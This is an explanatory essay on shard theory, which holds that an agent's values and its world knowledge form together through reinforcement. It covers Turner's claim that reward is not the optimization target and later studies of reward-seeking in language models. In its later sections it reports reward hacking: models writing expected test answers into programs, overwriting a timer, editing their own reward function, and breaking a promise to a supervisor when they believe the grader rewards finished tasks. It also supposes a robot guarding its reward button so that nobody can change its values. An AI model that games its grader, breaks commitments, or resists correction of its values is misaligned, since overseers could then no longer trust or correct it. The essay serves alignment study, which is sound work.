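# Shard theory's claim that values and world knowledge form together from reinforcement

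## Knowledge, goals and reward in a learning agent

Shard theory is a hypothesis about how a learning agent, whether a person or an AI system, acquires its values. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, set it out in 2022 in a series of essays on an online forum for AI alignment research. Alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people intend. Researchers in the field have long worried that a system might understand human wishes perfectly well and still not act on them. Shard theory offers an account of when that would happen.

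### A robot that makes coffee

Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), an announcement from a robotics company, describes a robot that makes espresso drinks on a professional machine, waits for the grinder, pours, and wipes the machine down afterwards. An agent's *policy* is the learned mapping from what it perceives to what it does. This robot's policy takes camera images and a written command as input and outputs arm movements. The *Introduction* to Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard textbook, treats the policy as the core of the agent because the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour.

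*Reward* is a number that a training process produces and uses to change the learner. In an animal, a built-in brain circuit does the same job. In *π*0.6*, the technical paper behind the robot, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) label each attempt at a task with its outcome, and the labels determine the reward. Learning from reward is called reinforcement learning. The learner tries things and gets the reward later, sometimes much later, without being told which movement was right.

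The delay makes it hard to tell which step caused a failure. Suppose the robot picks up the portafilter, the handled metal basket that holds the ground coffee, at a crooked angle and then cannot push it into the machine. The failure appears at the machine, but the crooked grasp caused it. *Credit assignment* is the process that determines which earlier computations a reward strengthens or weakens. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, a 2025 dissertation, ranks credit assignment among the most challenging parts of learning to make decisions in sequence.

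Physical Intelligence finds the mistake with a *value function*, a second network that forecasts the reward still to come from the current situation. For the coffee robot, it forecasts how many steps remain before the task is done. The *advantage* of an action is the reward collected during the action, plus the forecast after it, minus the forecast before it. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the forecast before the grasp is −40, for forty steps to go. A clean grasp takes five steps and leaves thirty-five, so its advantage is −5 − 35 + 40 = 0, which means it went as expected. A crooked grasp also takes five steps but leaves ninety, so its advantage is −5 − 90 + 40 = −55. If the robot then fumbles at the machine for sixty steps, with thirty still to go, the fumbling has an advantage of −60 − 30 + 90 = 0, because the forecast after the crooked grasp already included this delay, so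 only the grasp is counted as a mistake.

Training methods differ in how they use such scores. Policy-gradient methods make actions more likely when higher reward follows them. Amin and colleagues keep both good and bad actions in the training data, label each according to its advantage, and then prompt the trained policy for good ones. With either method, every *reinforcement event*, in which reward strengthens or weakens the computations that led to it, can slightly change the network. In Amin and colleagues' work, practice on the machine more than doubled both the success rate at espresso and the number of successful drinks per hour.

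However, the robot did not need reward to learn what a cup is. Its network was built from a vision-language model, which had already learned from images and text. Part of the network's training was predicting the next token, a small chunk of data such as a piece of a word. This is *self-supervised learning*, which means learning by predicting missing or upcoming data, without reward. The data contain the answers, so nobody has to grade the predictions. The robot also learned by imitation, from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* (2022) holds that the most intelligent reinforcement learners will all need some self-supervised training, because reward comes too rarely to make a network that starts out random very capable in a complicated world. He guesses that people do something similar when they predict what lies at the edge of their vision before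 turning their eyes to it, and learn from the surprises.

Learning to predict gives an agent a *world model*, the part of its knowledge that predicts how the world is and will be. A coffee robot with a good world model would predict that a full cup will spill when it tilts. Engineers often build the world model as a separate component. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists it as an optional element of reinforcement learning and describes it as the agent's understanding of its environment. Shard theory does not require a separate component, and its world model includes any knowledge the network uses to predict, wherever in the network that knowledge is stored.

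Such knowledge consists of *concepts*, internal representations of a kind of thing or fact that the learner can use in many situations. The robot has a concept of a cup if it uses the same internal pattern to represent the mug on the shelf and the espresso cup in the sink, and uses that pattern for pouring as well as grasping.

The word "value" has three meanings in this literature. In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is a forecast of reward, as in the value function above. In ordinary speech, a value is something a person cares about for its own sake. In shard theory, a value is any influence on decision-making that operates in some contexts and not in others. This meaning is broader than the ordinary one and does not directly involve forecasts.

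Reward also has two roles in the textbook account. Sutton and Barto write that the reward signal defines the goal of a reinforcement learning problem, and that the agent's only objective is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. This describes the problem an engineer has set. They also write that reward is the main basis for altering the policy, which describes cause and effect inside the learner, where receiving a number changes the policy. Early in the series, Turner took up the separate question of whether a policy changed in this way goes on to pursue reward as an aim of its own.

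### The objective as a separate part

An older picture, familiar from decision theory, describes an agent as a body of knowledge plus an objective that someone has stated separately. The agent chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o*, and U(*o*) is the score the objective gives that outcome. P contains all of the agent's knowledge and U all of its goals, so by construction new evidence updates only P.

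A *goal slot* is a place in an agent that holds its objective, which someone could replace without changing what the agent knows. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a long technical survey, still uses this picture. It opens with a diagram of an agent that stores a goal alongside its record of the state of the world and computes its own reward by comparing the two. The survey also covers goal-conditioned policies, which take the goal as an additional input. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the state of the world matches the goal and 0 otherwise. A coffee robot of this kind could receive the goal "full cup on the table" in the morning and "clean cup on the shelf" at night, and would use the same knowledge of cups for both.

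If an agent has a goal slot separate from its world knowledge, knowing what people want does not by itself make the agent pursue it. The agent can represent human wishes accurately, as it can other facts about the world, while its utility function U scores something else.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a device that pursues an objective without any understanding. The device, called the Outcome Pump, steers events toward the future that scores best on a function its owner has specified. It has a regret button, and any future in which the owner presses it gets a hugely negative score. When things go wrong, the owner reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and crushes him first, because a future in which he never presses it scores very well. One might still attribute this disaster to stupidity, since the pump has no understanding of what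 its owner meant.

In "The genie knows, but doesn't care", a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, Rob Bensinger describes a narrator who summons a superintelligence, wishes for his values to be fulfilled, and ends up in a heap of ashes. The narrator considers whether the genie was too stupid to understand him, too weak to deliver, or hated him, and rules out each. He overlooks the possibility that the genie understood the wish, probably better than he did, but did not have the goal of fulfilling it as he meant it.

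Bensinger was answering an objection from the AI researcher Richard Loosemore. Loosemore argued that a machine which took "maximize human pleasure" to mean a dopamine drip for everybody would be so confused about the world that it could never have become powerful. Bensinger agreed that a powerful machine would not be confused, but he denied that understanding human values accurately would make those values the machine's objective.

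An obvious fix is to instruct the machine to do what people mean. Bensinger replies that programmers have to write the first version of the system, which he calls the seed, before it understands much of anything. They therefore have to write the instruction as code, and their own grasp of human values is imperfect. When the seed improves itself, it does so by the standard it already has. It may later be able to explain exactly what its makers had in mind, and even predict that they would regret their choice of code, but by then nothing in its objective gives it a reason to switch. Bensinger grants that the right code would solve the problem, but he argues that nobody can leave the writing of that code to a machine that does not yet have it. He assumes throughout that the agent gets its objective from a programmer at the start and its knowledge separately, through later learning.

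### Telling knowing from caring

An agent *knows* a fact or a standard when it represents it correctly. It *cares* about something when that thing steers its decisions for its own sake. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum post about Yudkowsky's view of the dopamine case, describes how knowing without caring would look from outside. In its scenario, people protest that they never wanted the dopamine drip. The AI listens, understands them, corrects its beliefs, and recognizes that its programmers now see the goal as a mistake, but keeps pursuing it anyway.

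Suppose the coffee robot works for a family in which the grandfather must have decaffeinated coffee because of his heart. One can test whether the robot knows this by questioning it or, better, by having it make predictions about new cases, such as who will object if he gets regular coffee, or what will happen if he asks for something strong or a guest asks on his behalf. Correct answers are good evidence that the robot knows about the restriction but hardly any evidence that it cares, because accurate predictions about the family would be useful to an agent with almost any aim.

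To test whether the robot cares about the man's heart, an experimenter has to change its beliefs and watch its choices. Suppose the robot is told that somebody has swapped the contents of the two jars. If it cares, it will reach for the other jar. If it knows without caring, it will correctly report where the decaf is but keep using whichever jar is nearer. A robot might also fetch the right jar only because someone is checking or because it gets approval, so the experimenter has to vary the other consequences of the choice. They can stop checking, put the decaf on a high shelf where it takes longer to reach, and see whether the robot still chooses it. They can also leave the jars unlabelled, since only a robot that cares has a reason of its own to find out which is which.

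A single cup does not clearly show whether a robot cares about serving the right coffee. A robot that pours the wrong coffee may care but be clumsy or mistaken about the jars. The evidence for knowing without caring is a pattern in which the robot predicts correctly, is able to act on the prediction, and chooses as if the prediction made no difference. Evidence for caring is always weaker than one would like, since a robot that suspected a test could fetch the right jar to pass. Caring also comes in degrees, so a robot might climb to a high shelf for the right coffee but not go to the shop for it.

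### What shard theory claims

Pope, Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith began the series *Shard Theory* in July 2022, and its central essay followed in September. CHAI's one-paragraph summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, defines shards as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement events. According to the theory, a learning agent's values are these context-dependent influences, and reinforcement builds them out of the concepts the agent is forming about the world. Values and knowledge therefore form together, with no separate objective to be filled in. On this view, whether an AI that understands human values also cares about them depends on which of its concepts reinforcement has tied to its decisions.

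Shard theory counts any such influence as a value, so an agent can have a value in the theory's sense without caring in the sense defined above. For example, a robot that reaches for the blue jar whenever it sees one has such a value, but it may not care about anybody's heart.

In that example, if the decaf was always in the blue jar during training, reward followed both the man's health and the colour blue. Whether the theory holds up depends partly on what determines which concept ends up steering the robot. Two prior questions are what a reward changes inside a network and how a value could then form around a concept. An older puzzle is whether anyone can direct an agent at something like "his health" at all, since it exists partly as an idea in the family's heads.

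Other questions are about evidence. If genes specify human values directly, reinforcement shapes those values less than the theory supposes. Children may learn what is right well before they want to do it, which would bear on whether values and knowledge form together. Critics of the theory point to human evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who understand fitness and mostly do not care about it. Researchers have looked for shards in small networks, where they can examine and alter the parts, but it is unclear what would count as finding one. Language models further complicate the claim that values and knowledge form together, because they learn most of their concepts from text before they receive any reward.

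## July 2022: what a reward changes inside a network

In 1992 the computer scientist Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method that later ones still resemble. The learner takes an action, gets a reward, and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine what it does:

change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of log π(*a*)

Here π(*a*) is the probability the policy gave the action it took, and the step size is a small number the engineer picks. The gradient has one entry for each weight, which measures how fast log π(*a*) rises as that weight increases. Moving the weights along the gradient therefore makes the same action more likely in similar situations. The reward only scales the move and, if negative, reverses it.

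### One update by hand

A very simple coffee robot might have a single weight *w* and choose between the decaf jar and the regular one. It chooses decaf with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)). The gradient is 1 − *p* when the robot takes the decaf and −*p* when it takes the regular. The robot starts at *w* = 0, so *p* is 50%, and the engineer sets the step size to 0.5.

| Jar taken | Reward | Change in *w* | New chance of decaf |
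|---|---|---|---|
| Decaf | 1 | 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 56.2% |
| Decaf | 2 | 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 62.2% |
| Decaf | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Decaf | −1 | 0.5 × −1 × 0.5 = −0.25 | 43.8% |
| Regular | 1 | 0.5 × 1 × −0.5 = −0.25 | 43.8% |

After the update in the first row, the only trace of the reward is that *w* is now 0.25. The policy has no input for reward and no part that stores it. A reward of 2 with a step size of 0.25 would have produced the same robot, so nobody could tell from the robot which reward it had received. A large network has room for a representation of reward, and training might build one, but the update rule works just as well without it.

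### Turner's two claims

Turner's July 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" starts from this mechanical role. He predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward for its own sake as their main aim. He also denies that a reward function represents how good different outcomes are. Engineers often give a robot small rewards for intermediate steps, such as turning towards the right jar, although nobody cares which way the robot faces. The reward works if it strengthens useful computations. Turner therefore advises engineers to stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize and instead think about which computations their rewards will build. That advice could be sound even if some trained agent did pursue reward.

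He argues for the prediction with the example of someone who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as looking forward to the company or remembering that the shop is nearby. None of these thoughts is about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too, and after enough such evenings the person could come to care about reward itself. On this account, reward can make an agent value reward, but mainly if the agent already makes decisions by thinking about reward.

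The same goes for a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which was mostly about rubbish and bins. When the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, it could press the button itself, but its training has given it no motive to. A clever robot might avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish. Turner thinks people mostly avoid *wireheading*, triggering their own reward directly, for the same reason. Pope added that such a robot might still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values.

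Some theorems guarantee that a learning method will eventually find the policy with the highest reward, which appears to contradict this account. Turner answers that the guarantees require conditions, such as trying every action, that no real-world agent could meet and survive. If the guarantees held for people, a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world would make anyone travel there and become an addict.

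A counterexample to Turner's claim would be a *reward optimizer*, which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Such an agent need not represent reward or plan to get it. Turner accepts that some people value reward, and he expects intelligent agents to have some weaker values of this kind. He suspects that, unless they were very hungry, most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This is an awkward concession, although he adds that he does not know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal.

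In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not plan with a model of the world. Examples include REINFORCE and a widely used refinement of it, proximal policy optimization (PPO).

### Search, and learning to follow reward

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, falls outside that limit. It searches a tree of possible moves and uses a trained network to estimate how good each position is, so it doesn't have to play every line to the end. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, argued that such a program does optimize reward. If the search runs long enough, it reaches finished games, where the real result replaces the network's estimates and corrects their errors. Gwern sees the network as only a store of shortcuts for the search. When they are ahead, programs of this type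 will give up pieces or territory to make the win safer, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's strength does not come from searching directly on the reward. The search relies on a network that past rewards shaped, so the whole system may aim at something that correlated with reward in training. He agreed that reward would be the target if most of the strength did come from direct search on it. That leaves open how far search corrects the network in practice. Gwern's argument is strong for board games, where the rules determine exactly which positions are won. A robot in a kitchen would have to predict its rewards with a learned model, and searching longer would not correct an error in that model.

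Gwern's other objection applies even to model-free training. It uses an example from the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, in which a network chooses between two levers and only one gives a reward. REINFORCE trains a simple network to pull the left lever. If the experimenter then moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly changes its behavior. A second network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and the experimenter moves the reward between the levers many times during training. Its weights are then frozen. When the reward moves again, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches to the other. REINFORCE, a model-free method, has therefore produced a policy that keeps track of reward and acts on it.

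So a model-free training method does not guarantee that the policy will ignore reward. The example fits Turner's account of how a policy that uses reward would arise, since reinforcement strengthened the use of reward history because that history was available and useful. But it cannot test his definition of a reward optimizer, because the whole task is to pull the rewarded lever, so doing the task and getting the reward never require different actions.

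### Training on varied tasks

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, objected in December 2022 that varied training would weed out agents that pursue imperfect correlates of reward, and favour agents that act on a representation of reward itself. In a single kitchen, the colour blue might correlate perfectly with reward. But if the robot trained in many kitchens, some would keep their decaf in red jars, and a robot that follows blue would miss the reward there. If it also had to wash up, drive and program, hardly any feature except reward itself would correlate with reward in every task. Chan drew on machine-learning research in which rebalancing the training data was usually enough to remove misleading correlations. Turner had allowed for something similar earlier in 2022, when he wrote that a broad curriculum might strengthen thoughts about reward in every task, while strengthening thoughts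 about mazes only in maze tasks.

In his reply to Chan, Turner attacked the idea of selection for reward. Training that selects for reward selects equally for everything that always accompanied reward. If the goal in a training maze is the only red object, agents that seek red do as well as agents that seek reward. He compared Chan's reasoning to that of a gunsmith who knows a little about natural selection and concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles. Rifles would help wolves, but no series of mutations would produce them.

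Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because the update uses the gradient for the action the agent *took*. Suppose a video game contains a glitch that awards a million points for 300 precise moves in a row. An agent that never makes those moves gets no update towards them, however large the reward. Agents therefore often miss the highest reward even in training. In the same discussion, Turner estimated a 2 to 5 percent chance that agents will decide mainly on the basis of something very close to reward, and about a 60 percent chance that reward will matter to them at least somewhat for its own sake.

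The glitch argument is sound for strategies an agent never tries. But it does little to rule out reward-seeking in an agent that already has a concept of its grader, because such an agent may try strategies aimed at the grader all the time. Chan also did not need reward maximization to be exactly true. He preferred a comparison by the researcher Rohin Shah, in which reward maximization is like Newtonian mechanics and Turner's picture is like general relativity.

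Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns and what that implies for AI safety, thought Chan had left out the programmers. They do not want a system that games its rewards, so they will change the training method when they see one. They act as an outer loop around the training run and can keep it from selecting the agent with the highest possible reward. Chan answered that programmers need some measurement to decide when to stop, and that selecting on this measurement as well as the reward amounts to selecting on the sum of two imperfect measures. Turner disagreed, because no gradient flows from the stopping decision into the network. Picking the best of twelve finished runs supplies at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits of selection, far less than training does.

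Byrnes's own defence was that he has avoided cocaine all his life because he knows what it would do to him. An AI system might likewise develop without access to its own reward and, once it could foresee the effects of access, choose to avoid it. By the end he and Chan mostly agreed, with Byrnes calling reward-seeking a possible failure and Chan considering it quite likely by default, though far from inevitable.

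### Whether reward hacking refutes Turner

By 2025, language models were cheating on programming tasks often enough that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. This cheating is usually called *reward hacking*. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) formally defines it as optimizing an imperfect substitute for the reward the designers want while doing badly on the true reward. This definition concerns results, so a system can meet it regardless of its goals.

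In his reply, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner distinguishes two kinds of behaviour that are both called reward hacking. In *specification gaming*, the system finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. In *reward optimization*, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function to always return the largest possible number. Turner holds that nearly everything people have observed is specification gaming, which his 2022 essay did not address. A model that writes in the test answers has learned a trick that earned reward, but that alone is not evidence that it cares about reward.

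Turner had one experiment to cite on reward optimization. Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step into editing its own reward function, and Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against tampering, at least in that model. However, an agent could choose its actions for the sake of reward without tampering with how the reward is computed, and Turner admits that nobody had good data on that. He does not think a model's written reasoning settles the question either. A model that writes about getting a higher reward may mean only that it wants to do well, may be imitating what it has read about AI systems, or may want the reward as a means to something else.

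Turner also withdrew his 2022 argument that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for credit assignment to strengthen. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement begins. By his own account of how values form, reinforcement could then attach decisions to the concept of reward, and he now considers this more likely than he did. He still predicts that ordinary training alone will not produce a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a published study would have to show a system that chooses a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings, and that also tries to influence the signal itself.

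Readers of the essay applied the distinction to a model that was supposed to make a program run faster but instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. One saw little difference between this and hacking the reward. Another considered the timer an input to the reward function rather than part of it, like a camera that a robot's trainer watches. On that view, the case is specification gaming, although the boundary is thin. A third thought that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 "wants" to solve the task, where "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. Such a model might be dangerous for similar reasons even if it never tampers with its reward signal.

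### Models that think about their graders

Turner had asked for more careful tests of motive, and one appeared in July 2026. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders and checked whether the models' behaviour changed too. This is like telling the coffee robot that somebody has swapped the jars. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers about what the grader rewards. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate behaviour they had read about.

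Changing one belief was not enough. A model that learns that graders like a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to please the users. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership double ones, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

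gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when leadership prefers them

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. A model trained to please graders, for example, favored them over users by 81 percentage points on one coding feature. The check was less successful for a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

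They then applied the method to four snapshots of o3 from a training run before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew as reinforcement continued, while the gaps between other parties changed little. The increase was clear on some tests and doubtful on others. In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks and leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it believed the reverse. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

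These results bear on valuing reward, since beliefs about the grader changed what the model chose. The late snapshot had a value concerning its grader, in shard theory's broad sense of "value". The models behind the 9% figure even come close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because they usually gave up the task when they believed that the grader preferred honesty. But the promise also gave them a reason to keep their word, and the documents may have brought honesty to mind. The models also had no opportunity to influence the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure does not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it to protect some other aim. The results partly support Chan's argument, since sensitivity to the grader rose with training, but the study did not vary the diversity of the tasks.

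A result from the same method complicates Turner's separation. Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. On one coding feature, its average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. Reinforcing unintended solutions seems to have made both models more attentive to graders in general, apart from any broader misbehaviour such training may cause.

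Other evidence about models' motives is weaker. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, study models that reason about how people test and oversee them. In one transcript that OpenAI published, a model sets out to maximize its final reward but uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, which fits the innocent reading that it wants to do well. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests whether a model will follow a hint towards an odd number when a label promises reward for it. Models did not follow the hint when the label read "cost" or "loss", and over training they came to follow "score" and "grade" more. They were therefore responding to what the label meant, but the label was a word in the prompt, not the number that changes the weights. The released version of o3 also scored lower than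 the training snapshots, and a reader of that study suggested that safety training explained the difference.

Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally, and that suppressing this representation changes the model's behaviour and lowers its reward in training. So although a policy need not represent how it is graded, at least one does and uses the representation. Højmark and colleagues also cite a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. The exploits targeted the scoring, but a model whose only goal was to pass the task might do the same.

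It is disputed whether any of this carries over to ordinary use. *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 forum post, distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes that reward has instilled. Its author finds mostly reflexes in daily work. Claude Opus, for instance, can readily recognize that a user dislikes work that only looks successful, yet keep producing it. A model that was trying to please the user, or even to fool a careless judge, would adapt. One of the researchers behind the o3 study objected that models really do adjust to what they believe the grader wants. The post's author agreed that this happens in some settings but said everyday use is often different. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property that a model has on a particular kind of task and may lack on others.

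## September 2022: how a value is said to grow around a concept

In September 2022, Turner and Pope published the central essay of the series, which describes what they think reward puts into an agent. Turner's July essay had mainly covered what reward does not put there. In the September essay, they follow the growth of a single value, a baby's liking for juice. They assume that her cortex starts out close to random and that her brain learns from both prediction and reward. They call the story speculation and say they left out the hedges to keep it short.

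### From a reflex to a plan

Suppose the genome builds a simple circuit that gives reward when the taste buds detect sugar and the body needs food. A hungry baby picks up a pouch of apple juice and sips. The circuit gives reward, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that made her pick up the pouch, so she is more likely to pick one up again when it is within reach.

At this stage she has only a reflex. If a pouch appears in the middle of her view, her arm moves towards it. She has no world model, so she acts the same whether or not there is juice behind her.

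Meanwhile, she is learning a rough world model through prediction, and eventually she can represent juice in the room that she can't see. One day, with juice behind her, she happens to turn round. She sees the pouch, grabs it by reflex as before, and drinks. The reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab. Because her concept of juice behind her was active when she turned, she becomes more likely to turn whenever she believes there is juice behind her.

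The baby can next learn to plan, because learning to predict how her movements change what she sees has already given her most of what a simple planner needs. Reward can then strengthen a rule such as "if this movement will bring a juice pouch into view, make it". The rule depends on what she predicts she will see, so it can work in a room where she has never found juice before.

Other reward circuits are building other habits at the same time, and the habits conflict. A baby who keeps turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult ends up with neither. Pope and Turner expect learning to remove most of this dithering, so her brain must somehow combine the competing influences into one plan.

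### Shards and bids

A *shard* is a set of context-dependent influences on decisions that grew from similar past reinforcement events. The baby's juice-shard includes the grab, the turn and the planning rule, because drinking juice reinforced all three. Each is a *subshard*. Pope and Turner call an active shard's effect on the choice of plan *bidding*. The juice-shard bids for plans that the world model predicts will end in juice, which makes them more likely to be chosen, and it may bid against plans that won't.

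Turner said he did not intend the word "shard" to suggest little people bargaining inside the head. He guessed that even advanced shards share one world model rather than each having their own. He and Pope thought most shards were optimizers only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat is.

CHAI's summary gives a similar account of friendship. A friend's smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. Over time these thoughts form a friendship-shard.

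Pope and Turner give no formula for bidding. A weighted sum is about the simplest one that fits their description:

score(plan) = Σ *a*ᵢ(context) × *b*ᵢ(predicted outcome)

Here *a*ᵢ is how active shard *i* is in the current situation, and *b*ᵢ is how strongly it favours or opposes the outcome the world model predicts. For example, an adult might have a juice-shard and a friendship-shard. For each shard, *b*ᵢ is 10 for an outcome that contains its object, −10 for a future that has lost it for good, and 0 for anything else. In front of the fridge, *a*ᵢ is 0.9 for the juice-shard and 0.3 for the friendship-shard. On the sofa beside the friend, the figures are 0.4 and 0.8.

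| Plan | Score at the fridge | Score beside the friend |
|---|---|---|
| Drink juice alone | 9 | 4 |
| Talk with the friend | 3 | 8 |
| Wire up the brain's reward circuit and lose interest in everything else | −12 | −12 |

The same person, with the same knowledge, chooses juice in one place and company in the other. Pope and Turner use this dependence on context to explain some familiar behaviour. Turner noticed he is more inclined to make plans with friends when he is already with them. Most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few send what the shoes cost to save a child far away. On the shard account, this is because the events that reinforced helping children mostly happened face to face.

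These examples are weak evidence because Pope and Turner knew the behaviour before they explained it, and other theories of altruism can explain it too. A stronger test would use someone with an unusual history of reinforcement, such as an aid worker who had spent years receiving thank-you letters from children. The theory would predict that distance matters less to such a person.

### Juice or the sugar signal

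The wire loses in the table because the juice-shard favours juice, not activity in the sugar circuit. As in Turner's pizza example, the baby reached the reward by using her concept of juice, not by thinking about reward, so credit assignment tied her decisions to juice.

As an adult, she can predict that people with such wires stop bothering with juice, so her juice-shard bids against the operation. Pope and Turner apply the same reasoning to a pill that would make someone 10% more comfortable with murder. Most people would refuse it because their present shards bid against futures with more murder. If this is right, a reflective agent will tend to protect its existing values.

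However, the argument is less convincing about sweetness than about the reward signal. The taste comes just before the reward every time, and a baby can surely represent it, so a shard could form around the taste. The adult would then be just as happy with an artificially sweetened drink. The argument also assumes that the baby's brain does not choose actions by forecasting reward.

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder had already tied desire to reward learning in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). He treated the actions a desire motivates and the pleasure its satisfaction brings as typical effects of desire, whereas philosophers had usually defined desire by one or the other. On his theory, desiring something for its own sake means that representing it in the brain contributes to the reward signal that drives learning. A father desires his daughter's safety if representing her as safe helps to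 produce reward.

Schroeder's theory and shard theory both explain wanting by a link between representations and reward, but the causes run in opposite directions. Schroeder holds that a representation belongs to a desire because it helps produce reward now, while Pope and Turner hold that a concept belongs to a value because past reward tied it to decisions. If the sugar circuit failed and thinking of juice no longer contributed to reward, the desire for juice would disappear immediately on Schroeder's definition. On Pope and Turner's account, the juice-shard would remain, although it might fade once drinking juice stopped bringing reward.

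### What "together" means

The claim that values and knowledge form together could mean that the same events build both. It could mean that the two grow alternately in one network, with progress in each allowing progress in the other. Or it could mean only that values are made out of concepts the agent already has.

Pope and Turner credit the world model mainly to prediction error and values to reward, which counts against the idea that the same events build both. A single moment can supply both signals, as when the baby turns round, sees the pouch where she expected it, and drinks. But reward plays only a supporting part in building knowledge. Pope and Turner say that it may guide attention, so a baby who has learned to look for pouches will probably learn more about them.

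The juice example fits well with the idea that values and world knowledge grow by turns. The baby has the reflex before it learns the concept of hidden juice. The concept then extends the reflex, and the new behaviour changes what the baby sees and learns to predict. Pope and Turner also conjecture that the order in which the brain learns its concepts explains why people reliably come to care about things in the outside world. In a June 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope said that reward supervises people's thinking throughout their lives, and that a reward system that switched on only after childhood would be absurd.

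Still, each value in the story uses concepts the baby already has. She must have the idea of juice behind her before reward can tie that idea to turning around. Pope and Turner infer that babies have no durable values before they have a first world model. The text therefore suggests that values and knowledge grow by turns over childhood, with each value built from concepts that formed a little earlier.

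It is less clear that values and world knowledge must share one network. At the crucial step, the baby's habits "become intertwined with" her budding world model in one copy of the essay, but "exchange information with" it in another, which two separate systems could do. One reader proposed a much closer connection, in which the memory that licking the juice tasted sweet is both a miniature world model and part of the juice-shard. On that view, each shard has its own bit of knowledge, whereas Turner guessed that shards share a world model.

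Pope later gave prediction a larger role in forming values. In the AXRP interview, he distinguished people's preferences between plans from their tendency to think of certain plans at all. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think of a fire crew rescuing her, not of an explosion throwing her body clear, although that would also get her out. If this tendency comes from learning what people normally do, then part of what Pope calls values comes from prediction, and the 2022 essay separates prediction from the formation of values too sharply.

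A learner can form most of its world model without reward. It can learn a concept through prediction alone and never have an experience that ties that concept to a decision. So shard theory does not imply that an agent will care about everything it understands.

### The argument against a goal slot

The juice story also contains an argument that no separate objective is waiting to be filled in. It has four premises:

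1. Reward changes a learner only by strengthening or weakening the computations that led to it.
2. In a young learner, these computations are habits tied to particular situations, and they increasingly use the learner's concepts.
3. Planning grows out of the same habits, as reward strengthens rules that act on predicted outcomes such as getting juice.
4. No other process gives the learner an objective.

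If all four are true, the planner has particular things to plan for at every stage of its development. In Bensinger's picture of the genie, by contrast, the objective comes from a programmer and the knowledge comes from later learning.

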